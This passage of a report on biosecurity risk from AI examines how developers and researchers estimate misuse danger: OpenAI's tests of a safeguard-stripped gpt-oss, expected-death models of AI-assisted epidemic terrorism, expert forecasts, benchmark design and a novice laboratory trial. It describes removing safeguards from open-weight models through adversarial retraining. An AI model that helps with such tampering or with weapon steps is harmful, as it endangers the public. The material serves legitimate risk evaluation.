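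METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it carried out eight of the 17, including five of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one. As part of these changes, it corrected the test on published procedures, which had overestimated what models could do, and reran it on every model. It also gave gpt-oss more training on finding errors in procedures, which could have raised its score. The review therefore led to changes that could lower the estimate of the danger as well as changes that could raise it.

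The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the test on published procedures, the only one of the four on which o3 had not beaten the experts, was all that kept both o3 and gpt-oss below High. One outside recommendation was to drop that test from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that its other tests did not measure the same ability.

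METR also identified a scenario that OpenAI had left out. A biology start-up might retrain the model far more heavily than OpenAI did, for legitimate work, and then publish the new weights. A later attacker could then start from a much more capable model. OpenAI's "worst case" covered only what a group with a budget in the millions could do with the training methods of 2025.

### Why the result is a floor

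An experiment like the one by Wallace and colleagues establishes a lower bound on a model's potential for misuse, although they wrote of finding the "ceiling". If testers raise a model's score to 45 per cent, a score of 50 may still be possible. The researchers say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were fairly small and their software tools were basic. They did rule out one easy way to improve the model's biology scores, which was to have it answer several times and keep the most common answer.

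The result was still a reasonable estimate of the most to expect from an attacker in 2025 with less money and weaker methods than OpenAI. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as a way to get a tighter upper bound, which is correct in this limited sense. But the weights stay available while methods improve. Suppose the dangerous level is 50, the altered model scores 45 on release, and new techniques add eight points three years later. The model would then score 53, above the dangerous level, even though its developer had changed nothing, and the developer could not withdraw the released weights.

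A worst-case model also differs from a worst-case outcome. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce a working agent and release it, facing obstacles throughout. OpenAI assumed the worst case for access to the model and tried to do the same for elicitation, but it did not estimate how often anyone would attempt an attack, whether suppliers or the police would stop it, or how many people would die. Most of its test questions were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. The study can support a decision about publishing weights, but it does not provide the casualty estimates a health ministry would need to plan hospital capacity.

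### Open models in 2026

The comparison with o3 dates from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology, including the cheapest. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Showing that a model near today's frontier falls short of o3 would therefore reassure no one, and a developer about to publish such a model would have to test the altered version directly against the threshold.

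Few developers have published anything like OpenAI's study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only known case in which the developer of a frontier open-weight model reported tests of this kind before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation practices, and most met none.

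Later results are hard to compare with those for gpt-oss. In the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, released in August 2026, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, but readers can't tell from the rating alone which attacker Meta had in mind. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models. This finding applies mainly to careless or casual users, since people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST notes.

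Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks for safety work, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not to biology. Selected security partners tested the model first. Staging a release this way at least gives the developer some results before it releases the weights, which can't be undone.

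The guide that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI goes further than these releases. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial retraining a necessary step before an open release. They also want a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones. OpenAI kept the same threshold and applied it to the altered model. If tampering adds 10 points and the limit is 50, testing the altered model against 50 is equivalent to testing the published one against 40. Testing the altered model against 40 would count the tampering twice, though a developer might still want some extra margin because open weights reach more attackers and nobody monitors their use.

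### When every release raises the baseline

Measuring marginal risk requires an agreed baseline of existing alternatives, and the *International AI Safety Report* includes closed models in it. An open model that only matches a closed one therefore seems to add no risk, even though the closed model's developer can ban a suspicious customer. A fairer comparison would count only what attackers can get from the closed model despite its safeguards.

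Under the definition, a release could also reduce risk. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders and let outsiders find and fix flaws. OpenAI's biological tests measured only abilities that an attacker might use, so they could not have detected such a benefit.

A harder problem is that developers who apply the marginal test one after another can together pass the dangerous level without any of them breaking its own rule. Suppose that level is 60, the best open model scores 40, and every developer accepts an increase of up to 5 points. If each new model adds 4, the sixth scores 64. The Energy Department's argument about theft at Livermore had the same weakness, since one more laboratory always looks negligible beside 1,350 others.

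Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases raised open models to High or Critical without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend, but they also suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier rises, a model with the same abilities could need the strictest checks one year and qualify for the lightest a few years later.

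A fixed baseline would show the accumulated increase, because the sixth model in the example is 24 points above the starting point. It would not make the sixth developer's decision much easier, because attackers could still download the fifth model, which scores 60, and withholding the sixth would deny them only 4 more points. The marginal test correctly measures the effect of that one decision, but it gives none of the six developers a reason to withhold its model.

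## From a lone-attacker scenario to an estimate of harm

OpenAI measured how well an altered model answered questions, but this did not show how many people might die as a result. Righetti (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, tried to estimate that number in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He asked how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become, and how many more people would die each year, if a future AI system passed certain tests.

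### Why one narrow scenario

In Righetti's scenario, which he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", one to five people make a virus that spreads between people. They take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The outbreak counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

He chose epidemics because of their scale. Biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019 mostly involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin and killed nine people in total. Attacks like these would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten a year each killed over 100 people. An epidemic that kills 300,000 people adds 1,500 expected deaths a year if its annual probability rises by half a percentage point.

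He chose lone attackers because AI might help them the most. The studies he reviewed suggest that trained individuals and moderately funded groups may already be able to make a known virus, so AI would help them less.

Righetti says that other scenarios need their own analysis, including state weapons programmes and anthrax attacks by well-resourced groups. These could also be severe, since a 1993 US government study estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill 130,000 to 3 million people. Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system with the same abilities.

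### Turning arguments into inputs

The calculation has a simple core:

*expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it does*

AI could change any of the three. More people might try, more of them might succeed, or a successful attack might kill more people. Righetti divides the formula into six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

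For most factors, Righetti first sets out the arguments and then looks for numbers. On laboratory skill, for instance, some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even biologists with doctorates would struggle with a virus outside their field, while others thought most beginners could succeed with online resources. An earlier study had put a novice's chance of success at 0 to 5 per cent, a survey implied about 1 per cent for science graduates, and error rates in other technical work implied 0.02 per cent. Righetti settled on 1 per cent. The arguments show why the sources disagree, and choosing a number makes his own judgement explicit, so readers who disagree can substitute another.

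He then supposes that an AI system has passed two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. His main estimates are below.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
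|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

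Righetti's summary tables label the fourth row as the share of people caught or stopped, but he uses it as the share who get through. For all three groups, he estimates a 20 per cent chance (range 10 to 40) that a release becomes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths (range 100,000 to 10 million) if it does. He bases the death estimate mainly on records of natural epidemics.

### What the estimate shows

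Righetti ran these ranges through a simulation like the one used for the American event tree. The brackets show where 90 per cent of the results fell.

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic each year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| AI passes both tests | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |
| AI also helps to find a more dangerous virus | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

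With AI, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try.

Part of the increase comes from an assumption that neither test measures. Righetti assumed that graduates and others would become twice as willing to attempt an attack if they knew AI improved their chances. Multiplying his main estimates gives about 1.1 per cent a year with this assumption and 0.7 per cent without it, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the rise from today's level. The assumption is plausible, but a laboratory trial would not test it.

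The death tolls Righetti calls expected deaths are medians of his simulated results, so they give little weight to the rare results with enormous tolls. Multiplying his main estimates for today gives about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the headline figure. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape he uses for several inputs, their mean is around 8,000. An official comparing costs with benefits would normally want the mean, so on Righetti's assumptions the headline figure probably understates the expected harm.

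Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths in the second scenario at about $100 billion a year, and concludes that both AI scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That comparison is awkward because the definition describes how bad an outcome is. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would meet it with or without AI, and the second scenario changes only its probability. His other comparison, with Britain's National Risk Register, fits better because the register scores likelihood separately. On its two-year scale for attacks, the chance rises from about 0.3 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, which raises the likelihood score from 2 to 3.

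All these figures assume that nobody adds new safeguards. Righetti thinks the figures justify targeted safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests. But he warns against overreaction because natural pandemics and other public health problems also need attention, even if this risk amounts to tens of thousands of expected deaths a year.

### Small changes in small probabilities

An example with invented numbers shows why this kind of estimate is so sensitive. If people attempt a crude attack ten times a year, succeed one time in ten, and kill 20 people each time they succeed, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year. If someone attempts to start an epidemic once in ten years, succeeds one time in 100, and kills a million people when they do, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

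Now an AI system raises the crude attack's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and the epidemic's from 1 to 1.1 per cent. The first change is easy to notice and adds 20 expected deaths a year, while the second adds 100.

A researcher could detect the first change with a few hundred volunteers, but would need roughly 160,000 people in each group of a trial to detect the second reliably. No practical experiment could therefore find the second change, which matters most to the total, so any estimate of it has to rely on judgement.

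### Asking experts for the probability

One alternative is to ask people for the final probability directly instead of estimating each factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute asked for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

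The median expert said 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. When the institute added safeguards to the influenza case, the median fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. Under these safeguards, AI companies kept their models closed and made them harder to trick, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Righetti's main figures include no such reduction, because he estimated the risk before safeguards.

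The survey's 0.3 per cent is close to Righetti's 0.15 per cent, but the two figures describe different events. The survey set a higher death toll, which should lower the probability, and it included attackers of every kind, which should raise it. The figures also aren't independent, since Righetti worked on the survey and used its answers as evidence for his inputs. A newer poll by the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much the definition matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event, whether or not it involved biology, would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage.

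Most respondents thought AI would not match top virologists on a test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's forecasts for that case implied a risk of about 1.5 per cent. Yet when the institute later put a similar question to 77 people, the median was again 0.3 per cent, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The comparison is rough, because the two panels had different members and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that the first panel expected a model with that test score to be more dangerous than the second panel judged such models to be.

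Parry and colleagues also include laboratory accidents in their "human-caused" outbreaks. To estimate the probability of an attack, a reader would have to know how much of the 0.3 per cent to remove, which can't be worked out from the median.

### Scoring a model's instructions

In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) wanted a number that software could calculate for every new model. They asked a small open-weight model with reduced safeguards for instructions on making several weapons. Their software split each answer into steps and compared the wording of each step with similar statements from standard tests to estimate the chance that the step was right. It then multiplied these chances together and by the average number of people killed or injured in past attacks with the same weapon.

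For anthrax, the estimated chance of success was 1.18 per cent and past attacks caused about 50 casualties on average, which gives a score of 0.58 casualties per attempt. For sarin, a chemical weapon, the estimated chance was lower, at 0.82 per cent, but past attacks caused over 2,300 casualties on average, so the score was 18.94.

Kim and Potluri then multiplied each score by 30, the number of mass murders they counted in the United States in 2017, to get a yearly total, which for sarin is 568 casualties. This makes sense only if sarin attempts are as frequent as mass murders of other kinds, but their own table lists just five major sarin events since 1975. The score per attempt is easier to defend, but it measures danger, not uplift. Because the method estimates harm from past attacks, it cannot represent a deliberate epidemic, which has never happened.

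As a check, two people with doctoral-level training rated the same instructions. For sarin, they put the chance of success at 0.5 per cent, fairly close to the software's figure. For anthrax, they put it at 16.5 per cent, 14 times the software's figure, which would raise the score from 0.58 to about 8. Kim and Potluri see the disagreement as a reason to use a consistent measure alongside expert judgement. They call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate but argue that it is still reliable for comparing safeguards, since better instructions always produce a higher score. That holds if the software can recognise better instructions, and the anthrax result leaves some doubt about whether it can.

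They also acknowledge that the method assumes an attacker who asks only once, can't check the answer, and needs only correct information to succeed. The first two assumptions make the attacker too weak, the third makes the attack too easy, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### When the steps are not independent

Both calculations multiply the chances of separate steps, which is correct only if the chance for each step assumes success at the earlier ones. Using averages for the whole group can give an answer that is far too low. For example, half of the people who try a two-step plan might have an 80 per cent chance at each step, and the other half 20 per cent. The average is 50 per cent a step, which multiplies to 25 per cent for the whole plan. But 64 per cent of the more capable half and 4 per cent of the other half complete both steps, so the true figure is 34 per cent. The gap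 grows with the number of steps. For six steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6 per cent, while the true figure is 13 per cent.

Multiplying average probabilities can also overstate the chance of success. Suppose half of the attackers work slowly, which gives them an 80 per cent chance of technical success but only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding detection, while the other half rush and have the reverse. Both averages are 50 per cent, so multiplying them gives a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at both, but only 16 per cent of each half do. Leaving out a step also overstates the chance of success, because it treats that step as certain to succeed.

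Righetti accepts the first problem and says several of his reviewers raised it. He replies that he estimated the chance of getting past practical obstacles only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, and that he raised the figure because such people are probably more able or more determined than most. He made this adjustment by judgement rather than with a formal correlation so that readers could follow the model and change it.

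AI makes this adjustment harder. If a system helps ordinary graduates succeed in the laboratory, those who succeed will be less exceptional and should do worse at the practical steps. Righetti assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel this out, so he left the figure unchanged. As a result, his estimate does not visibly rise when a system passes the second test, on attack plans. He was more explicit about the interaction between ability and motive. When he raised only graduates' laboratory success, to 10 per cent, his estimate stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it passed 100,000.

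Kim and Potluri defend their method by calculating that variation of about 10 per cent in the chances of individual steps changes the final score by only about 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the chances vary around a correct average. If each of ten steps is a tenth less likely to work than estimated, the chance of completing them all falls by about two-thirds.

Both methods also use a fixed share of people who attempt an attack, so neither can show attackers adapting to a new defence. The National Research Council found the same fault in the American event tree.

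### Checking the inputs

Righetti considers willingness to attempt an attack especially hard to estimate. His list of historical cases, which covers roughly 30 years, contains about two people with a science degree who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. Public records may miss many more. Some specialists told him that the number of Americans who intend to use ricin each year is over 30 times the number of public incidents.

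History can't settle the matter, because 50 years without an epidemic attack would be more likely than not whether the annual chance of one were 0.15 per cent or 1.05 per cent. The probability of seeing none in that time would be 93 per cent at the lower rate and 59 per cent at the higher.

Laboratory skill is easier to test, and experts predicted it poorly. Before a trial in which beginners attempted basic laboratory tasks, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict how many would succeed with AI. The median forecast was 27 per cent, and the virologists' was 40 per cent, but only about 5 per cent succeeded. Afterwards, the panel's median forecast of a large outbreak fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, so most of their uncertainty was evidently about inputs they could not test.

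Some of Righetti's inputs are hard to check for other reasons. He withheld part of his reasoning on whether a release would become an epidemic because it is sensitive, but offered to share it with some decision-makers. The share of graduates who would get past practical obstacles is 26 per cent in his main tables, 33 in his summary and 50 in the text. Using 50 per cent for both groups without doctorates would raise his estimate with AI from about 1.1 to 2 per cent a year.

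To test his judgement, Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and enter their own values. Their combined medians were close to his, though somewhat lower with AI. By their estimates, AI raised the chance of an epidemic from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and the deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But the reviewers had already read his draft, which may have pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this and points to the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen his estimates. Even after reading the draft, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

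Righetti doesn't claim that more analysis would remove the uncertainty, but he argues that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that a simple model can at least help them see which assumption they disagree about. Readers can enter their own numbers in an online version. Sceptics may reply that putting a number on a guess gives it authority. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, called existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature". Anyone who reads Righetti's ranges will see how speculative his estimate is, but an official who is told only "14,000 deaths a year" would not know that the range runs from 1,000 to 305,000.

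The official would also learn nothing about the scenarios Righetti left out. If a state programme using AI added 500 expected deaths a year, the total would barely change, but if it added 50,000, safeguards designed around lone attackers would miss most of the danger. Other scenarios can only add to Righetti's result, so it is a lower bound, as he describes it, provided his estimate for lone attackers is not too high. That estimate could be too high, since at the bottom of his range the deaths with AI are fewer than his central estimate for today.

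## Testing a scenario with question sets and a laboratory trial

Righetti's estimate starts from an AI system that has passed certain tests, so it is only useful if someone can run tests that stand in for the attack he describes. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure safer things, such as written answers about biology or success at a harmless laboratory task. Each substitute leaves out some part of the real attack, as a question set about bacterial weapons and a laboratory trial with beginners both show.

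### From attackers to questions

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project, run by the research companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, published three papers in December 2025. The first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), criticises earlier benchmarks for being long lists of loosely related questions. A model that scores 25 per cent on such a list can look safe, but if its correct answers cover one task from beginning to end, an attacker could get everything needed for that task. Earlier lists also didn't distinguish between attackers of different ability, and they left out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding the police.

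The project therefore started with a generic attack and broke it into smaller parts. Ten biosecurity experts helped to divide it into nine broad categories and 27 narrower elements, starting with the decision to use a biological weapon at all. That decision is included because access to a model might make people more confident of success and so more willing to try, which Righetti also assumed. The experts then listed 117 tasks and noted whether each was essential or just helpful. Ackerman and colleagues give the full list only to vetted users, because the tasks in order could serve as a plan for an attack.

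To represent different attackers, the researchers had seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training write down what an attacker might ask to complete each task. They reasoned that a beginner asks different questions from a state's weapons scientists. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on every task. But a graduate student who imagines being a terrorist may not ask what a real one would. The researchers accept this limit. As far as they know, nobody who writes such benchmarks has planned a biological attack, and a determined attacker might think of a route they missed.

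The researchers included weak attackers because they consider these attackers more likely than strong ones to attempt an attack, more likely to benefit from a model's help, and still able to do substantial harm. This is closer to reasoning from expected harm than to looking for the worst case.

### Removing what a search engine can answer

The 15 writers produced 2,991 questions. The researchers removed those that were easy to answer without AI, merged overlapping ones, and set aside those about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

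The next step was to write prompts, the exact wording to give a model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidates from online writers, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and then checked whether a good answer to each prompt would give someone more than an ordinary search could. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven of the candidates.

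A prompt could pass the search test because the information is not online, needs more analysis than simple searches allow, or takes hours to collect, or because the search produced a wrong answer. These reasons are not equally worrying. The first is more serious than the third, because a model that supplies information unavailable elsewhere removes an obstacle, whereas saving a few hours makes little difference to a patient attacker.

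With this filter, researchers set the search baseline once, when they choose the prompts, so a developer doesn't need a control group for every new model. But the filter becomes outdated as search engines improve. If search engines couldn't answer a prompt in 2025 but a better one can in 2027, a model's good answer no longer shows an advantage over the tools available.

### What the pilot found

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the question set on one open model. It refused only 8.1 per cent of the prompts, under elicitation meant to keep refusals low, so they withheld its name to avoid attracting people who wanted to misuse it. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers. On scales of 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for the hazard they would pose if public.

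The researchers set two score limits, 6 for cautious users of the benchmark and 8 for more tolerant ones. They also tried different rules for deciding when an answer counts as a concern.

| An answer counts if experts rated it | At or above 6 | At or above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Either hazardous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |

Ackerman and colleagues treat the two rules as a lower and an upper bound. The same answers can therefore put the share of concern anywhere from 1 to 48 per cent. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it a B+ under the cautious limit and an A− under the tolerant one. (Their count on a third, weighted score doesn't quite add up. They report 124 answers over the cautious limit, which is 13 per cent of 942, but their table gives 10.1 per cent.)

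A grade like this helps a developer judge whether a new version is worse than the last, but it is a poor guide to a worst case. One per cent of 942 is about nine answers. Nine dangerous answers about successive steps of one attack could matter more than hundreds of others, while nine about unrelated tasks may be of little use to anyone. The pilot found no drastic differences between the nine categories, which is some evidence that the dangerous answers were not clustered. But each category covers about 13 tasks on average, so this comparison could miss a cluster within a single task.

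The pilot also inferred uplift, without measuring it, from a model's ability to answer prompts that search can't easily answer. That inference may not hold for real users, as the biology result of Gupta and colleagues suggests.

### Many scenarios or one worst case

The project's set covers many attackers and stages but averages fewer than nine prompts per task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50 per cent, chance alone could put its measured rate on nine prompts anywhere from about 17 to 83 per cent. With 100 prompts, the range narrows to 40 to 60 per cent. An evaluator who can run 1,000 prompts and cares about one scenario with ten tasks could ask 100 about each and learn which steps the model can really help with. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, follows a similar principle, that tasks should match the steps of a route to harm so that the combined results indicate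 success at the whole route.

Attackers don't have to follow the scenario chosen for testing, and a model that fails at that attack may be good at another. A negative result under harsh conditions is good evidence about milder cases when only the model changes, such as when its safeguards are removed. It is weaker evidence when the agent or method changes, because an attack with a simpler agent may need different skills, not just fewer.

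Even the project's broad set covers only bacteria, so it leaves out the virus epidemics on which Righetti's whole estimate is based. An evaluator might do best to start with a broad set to find the tasks at which a model is strong, then test those tasks in depth. The project's set allows this because every prompt belongs to a known task.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Someone who reads a correct answer may still be unable to put it into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and chance decided which of the 153 participants got help from an LLM. Participants had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques, and 81 per cent were undergraduates.

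For eight weeks, 76 of them used only the internet, and 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results. Before being assigned to groups, everyone had four hours of training in using a language model.

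The researchers chose five harmless tasks, none involving a dangerous virus, that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three tasks in the core series were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

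These stand-ins are much closer to a real attack than written questions are, but they leave a lot out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They practised the steps separately rather than as one project, and the researchers had simplified some steps, particularly the DNA work. A person who completed the core sequence would have shown useful skills, but not the ability to build a virus on their own.

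### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but both were far lower. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

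A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the effect of AI between a loss of about 10 percentage points and a gain of about 7. Righetti's scenario, in which science graduates try to make an influenza virus, assumed a gain of ten points. The trial is therefore evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners that much help, although its participants and tasks differed slightly from those in his scenario. It does not rule out that AI doubles a beginner's small chance of success.

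The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the results with starting assumptions to give a range of plausible effects. They estimated that someone with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary result. Using the same model, they estimated a gain of 1.32 times for the whole core sequence, well below the nearly threefold gain that would result from multiplying 1.42 across three tasks.

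AI helped most clearly with getting started. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. They also grew the cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this partial progress into success.

### Why the models did not help more

The participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have been enough.

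The models also made mistakes, particularly in the DNA task, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

The trial's result will go out of date sooner if beginners failed because the chatbot gave them wrong advice, since it would then be a much weaker guide to how they would do with a more accurate model. A more accurate model would change little if they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice. The reanalysis makes wrong advice a more plausible explanation than it looked in February, but better written answers from a chatbot are not yet evidence that beginners would succeed in the laboratory.

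### Which scenario the trial tests

The trial set one of a scenario's six parts near its worst value, since participants had models without filters. It set the attacker near the mildest value, a beginner working alone, and did not include the defences of suppliers and police. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

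A skilled attacker might gain more or less than these beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a precise follow-up question, so they may get help from a model that would only mislead a student. But experts also already know much of what the model could teach them. The trial has no data on either possibility. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss, or of what people could do with extra software built around a model.

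Righetti doesn't know whether such a trial overstates or understates AI's real-world effect, even for beginners. Participants worked only four hours a day and had to promise not to study at home, whereas a real attacker might spend months learning to use the models well. But the attacker would also have to find a laboratory and stay hidden.

Trials with skilled attackers would be much harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students. Success at designing something new is also difficult to define, whereas it is easy to check whether cells are alive. The work also needs closer supervision because the results could be dangerous.

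The beginners' trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker question sets still predict what people can do. This assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a risk. Developers can't do that once they have published a model's weights, so trials of open models would have to happen before release.

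### Screen tasks and 2026 models

Novices do much better with AI when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, which appears to be an odds ratio. Their success rate rose a little over threefold, which is the fairer figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, based on this contrast, that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

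Results also vary between screen tasks. On one set of long written virology questions, the internet group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which is no real difference. An evaluator who used only that set would have reported no uplift.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by early November 2026. The nearest equivalents are planning exercises, such as the ones Anthropic ran for Mythos 5. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller exercise, in which 20 people wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either the new model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant and was strongly influenced by one outlier.

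Beam's developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but this comparison cannot establish that. Comparing two AI models can show whether the newer one helps much more than the older one, but not whether both help people much more than the internet does. Twenty people would be too few to settle the question anyway.

Forecasters expect only slow progress if the laboratory trial is repeated. After their panel had seen the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues asked it what share of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a repeat. The median answer was 7 per cent for 2026 and 11 per cent for 2030. The panel had greatly overestimated the first result, so its new forecasts may be too low.

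The panel also considered a worse result, in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it. Its median forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk. On this view, much of what determines whether harm occurs lies outside the laboratory, and no trial of laboratory skill can measure it.

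### Stating in advance what a score would mean

A reader who sees only a score can't tell which of these losses matter. McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM reporting standard to address this problem for chemical and biological benchmarks. They drafted its 28 criteria, then revised them using comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A reviewer gives a developer's report a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

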